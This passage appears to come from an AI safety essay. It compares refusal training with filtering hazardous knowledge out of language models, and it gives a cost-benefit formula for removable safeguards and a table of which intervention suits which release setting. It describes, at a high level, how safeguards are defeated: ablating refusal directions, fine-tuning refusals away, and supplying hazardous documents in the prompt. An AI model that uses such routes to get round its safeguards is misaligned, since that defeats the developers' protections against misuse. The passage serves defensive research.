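The best argument for combining refusal with capability removal is that they fail in different ways. If someone strips the refusals out of a filtered model, there is little hazardous knowledge to recover. In ordinary use, refusal may stop the model from using hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could be useful for served models too. The combination still fails against someone who can both retrain the model and supply a document containing the hazardous information.

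A model that lacks knowledge of a field might also make less use of documents it is given. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and suspect that the same is true of language models. To their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

It may seem pointless to train an open-weight model to refuse when people can remove the refusals. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do so. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) turns the question into a comparison between two releases of the same model, one with removable safeguards and one without. If the releases are otherwise equally beneficial and equally hard to reverse, the safeguards are worthwhile when

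δm > βfd.

Here m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter, d is the model's reach among defenders, f is the friction that the safeguards add to their work, and β is the weight given to defence. Suppose misuse would do 10 units of harm, the safeguards deter 60% of it, and defensive use is worth 40 units. If refusals reduce that defensive value by 10%, the safeguards prevent 6 units of harm and lose 4 units of value. If refusals reduce it by 20%, the loss is 8 units and the model would be better without them. Refusals that are easy to remove can therefore be worth having, provided they don't hinder too much legitimate work.

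A more ambitious idea is to spread refusal across so many directions that ablating them would damage the model. There would then be less need to remove skills, and defenders could keep those skills. Training on refusals with varied openings might do this. In a small model, it made ablating a single direction less effective.

Spreading refusal across more directions would make it harder to ablate, but not necessarily harder to train away. Refusal could replace capability removal only if undoing it took about as much training as learning the hazardous skill from scratch. Nothing tested so far comes close. The goal may also be inherently hard to reach, because refusal only selects between responses, so an attacker can retrain that choice and leave the model's knowledge alone. Spreading refusal out might still be worth the effort if it stopped people from removing safeguards with a quick edit.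 The case for relying on it would be much stronger if a model's refusals survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning by an independent team.

Whether it is better to change a disposition or remove a capability depends on who can change the weights, whether anyone will try to undo the change, and how much else relies on what the developer wants to remove.

| Situation | Preferred target | Evidence needed |
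|---|---|---|
| Served model with a hazardous skill that defenders also need | Access to the skill, through refusals, filters and vetting | Attacks on the whole system, including any fine-tuning service, and the rate of mistaken blocks |
| Open-weight model, hazardous knowledge confined to one field | The capability, by filtering before training, with refusal as a second layer | Retraining by an outside team with a realistic budget, with and without supplied documents |
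| Open-weight model that may be able to write dangerous exploits | The decision to release, until someone shows that the skill can be removed separately | Performance after malicious fine-tuning, compared with models already available |
| Unwanted disposition such as sycophancy | The disposition | Tests of related behaviour, repeated after ordinary further training |
| Too many refusals in one subject | Refusal in that subject, while rehearsing other refusals | Refusal rates across many other subjects |
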